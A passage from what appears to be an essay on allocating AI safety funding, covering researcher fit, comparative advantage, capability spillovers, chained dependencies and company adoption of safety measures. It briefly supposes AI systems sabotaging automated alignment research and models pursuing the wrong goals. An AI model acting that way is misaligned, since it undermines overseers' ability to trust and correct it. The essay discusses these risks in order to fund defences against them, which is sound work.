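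Philanthropic funders face a milder version of this choice. They could save money to buy computing later, when AI systems will do far more research per dollar. But they can't use those systems well without trained staff and trusted tests, which take years to build up. That favours spending now on staff and tests, and saving some money for work that AI systems will soon do more cheaply.

### Personal fit

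All of this treats researchers as interchangeable, but they are more productive in some areas than in others. The interpretability researcher who criticised the comparison with investors said he was much more productive in his own area than in anything else he had tried.

In the example with three worlds, an ordinary team gains 0.35 points by preparing for the middling world and 0.075 by preparing for the hard one. A team five times as good as others at hard-world problems, and no better at the rest, would gain 0.375 points by preparing for the hard world, so it should work on those problems.

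How good people are at one kind of work compared with another matters, as well as how good they are overall. Suppose a funder needs one researcher in each of two agendas. Ana would produce 10 units in interpretability or 6 in control, while Ben would produce 5 in interpretability or 4 in control. Ana is better at both, but the funder should put her in interpretability and Ben in control, because that produces 14 units in total and the opposite assignment produces 11.

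### Safety work that speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable or more useful, and so brings dangerous systems closer. It may also be work that companies would do anyway because it helps them sell products. A funder can allow for both:

net gain = (gain if nobody else does the work) × (chance that nobody else would do it) − (harm from speeding up AI)

The 0.35 points that a team could gain in the middling world fall to an expected 0.14 if there is a 60% chance that a company would do the same work at the same time. If the work also brings advanced AI a little closer, adding 0.07 points of risk, the net gain is 0.07 points. That is slightly less than the 0.075 points from preparing for the hard world, so preparing for the hard world now ranks higher.

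Researchers disagree about how large such harms are. In discussion of the proposed even split, one critic argued that better control would make AI more useful, speed up the race between companies and make a pause harder to arrange. A supporter of control research doubted that it would have much economic effect. Without at least a rough estimate of these harms, a funder can easily overrate agendas that are dangerous mainly because they benefit companies.

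### Work that depends on other work

Many agendas are useful only if something else goes well. A method for verifying an international agreement is useful only if countries reach one, and automated alignment research requires some assurance that the AI systems aren't sabotaging it. If a plan depends on eight independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, its chance of success is only 43%.

A second line of defence can help a great deal. Google's April 2025 safety plan is first to keep a model from pursuing the wrong goals, and then to limit the harm if it pursues them anyway. If two independent lines of defence each had a 43% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 68%. In practice, both may depend on the same conditions, such as the company having enough time, which would make the improvement smaller.

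Safety agendas may depend most often on companies' willingness to use the results. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has said that he knows of about 40 fairly easy measures that would probably remove much of the danger of misalignment, but he has become far less hopeful about how many of them companies will have time for. Suppose known methods would cut the risk by ten percentage points if companies used them, and there is a 20% chance that they will. The expected cut is two points. Making the methods a tenth more effective would raise it to 2.2 points, as would making companies a tenth more likely to use them (22% instead of 20%).

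A funder should therefore pay for whichever improvement is cheaper. The head of one think tank believes persuasion is now usually the cheaper one. Researchers outnumber advocates by more than three to one in US AI governance, and he would like there to be at least as many advocates as researchers. His organisation does this kind of advocacy, and he advises readers to discount his view accordingly.
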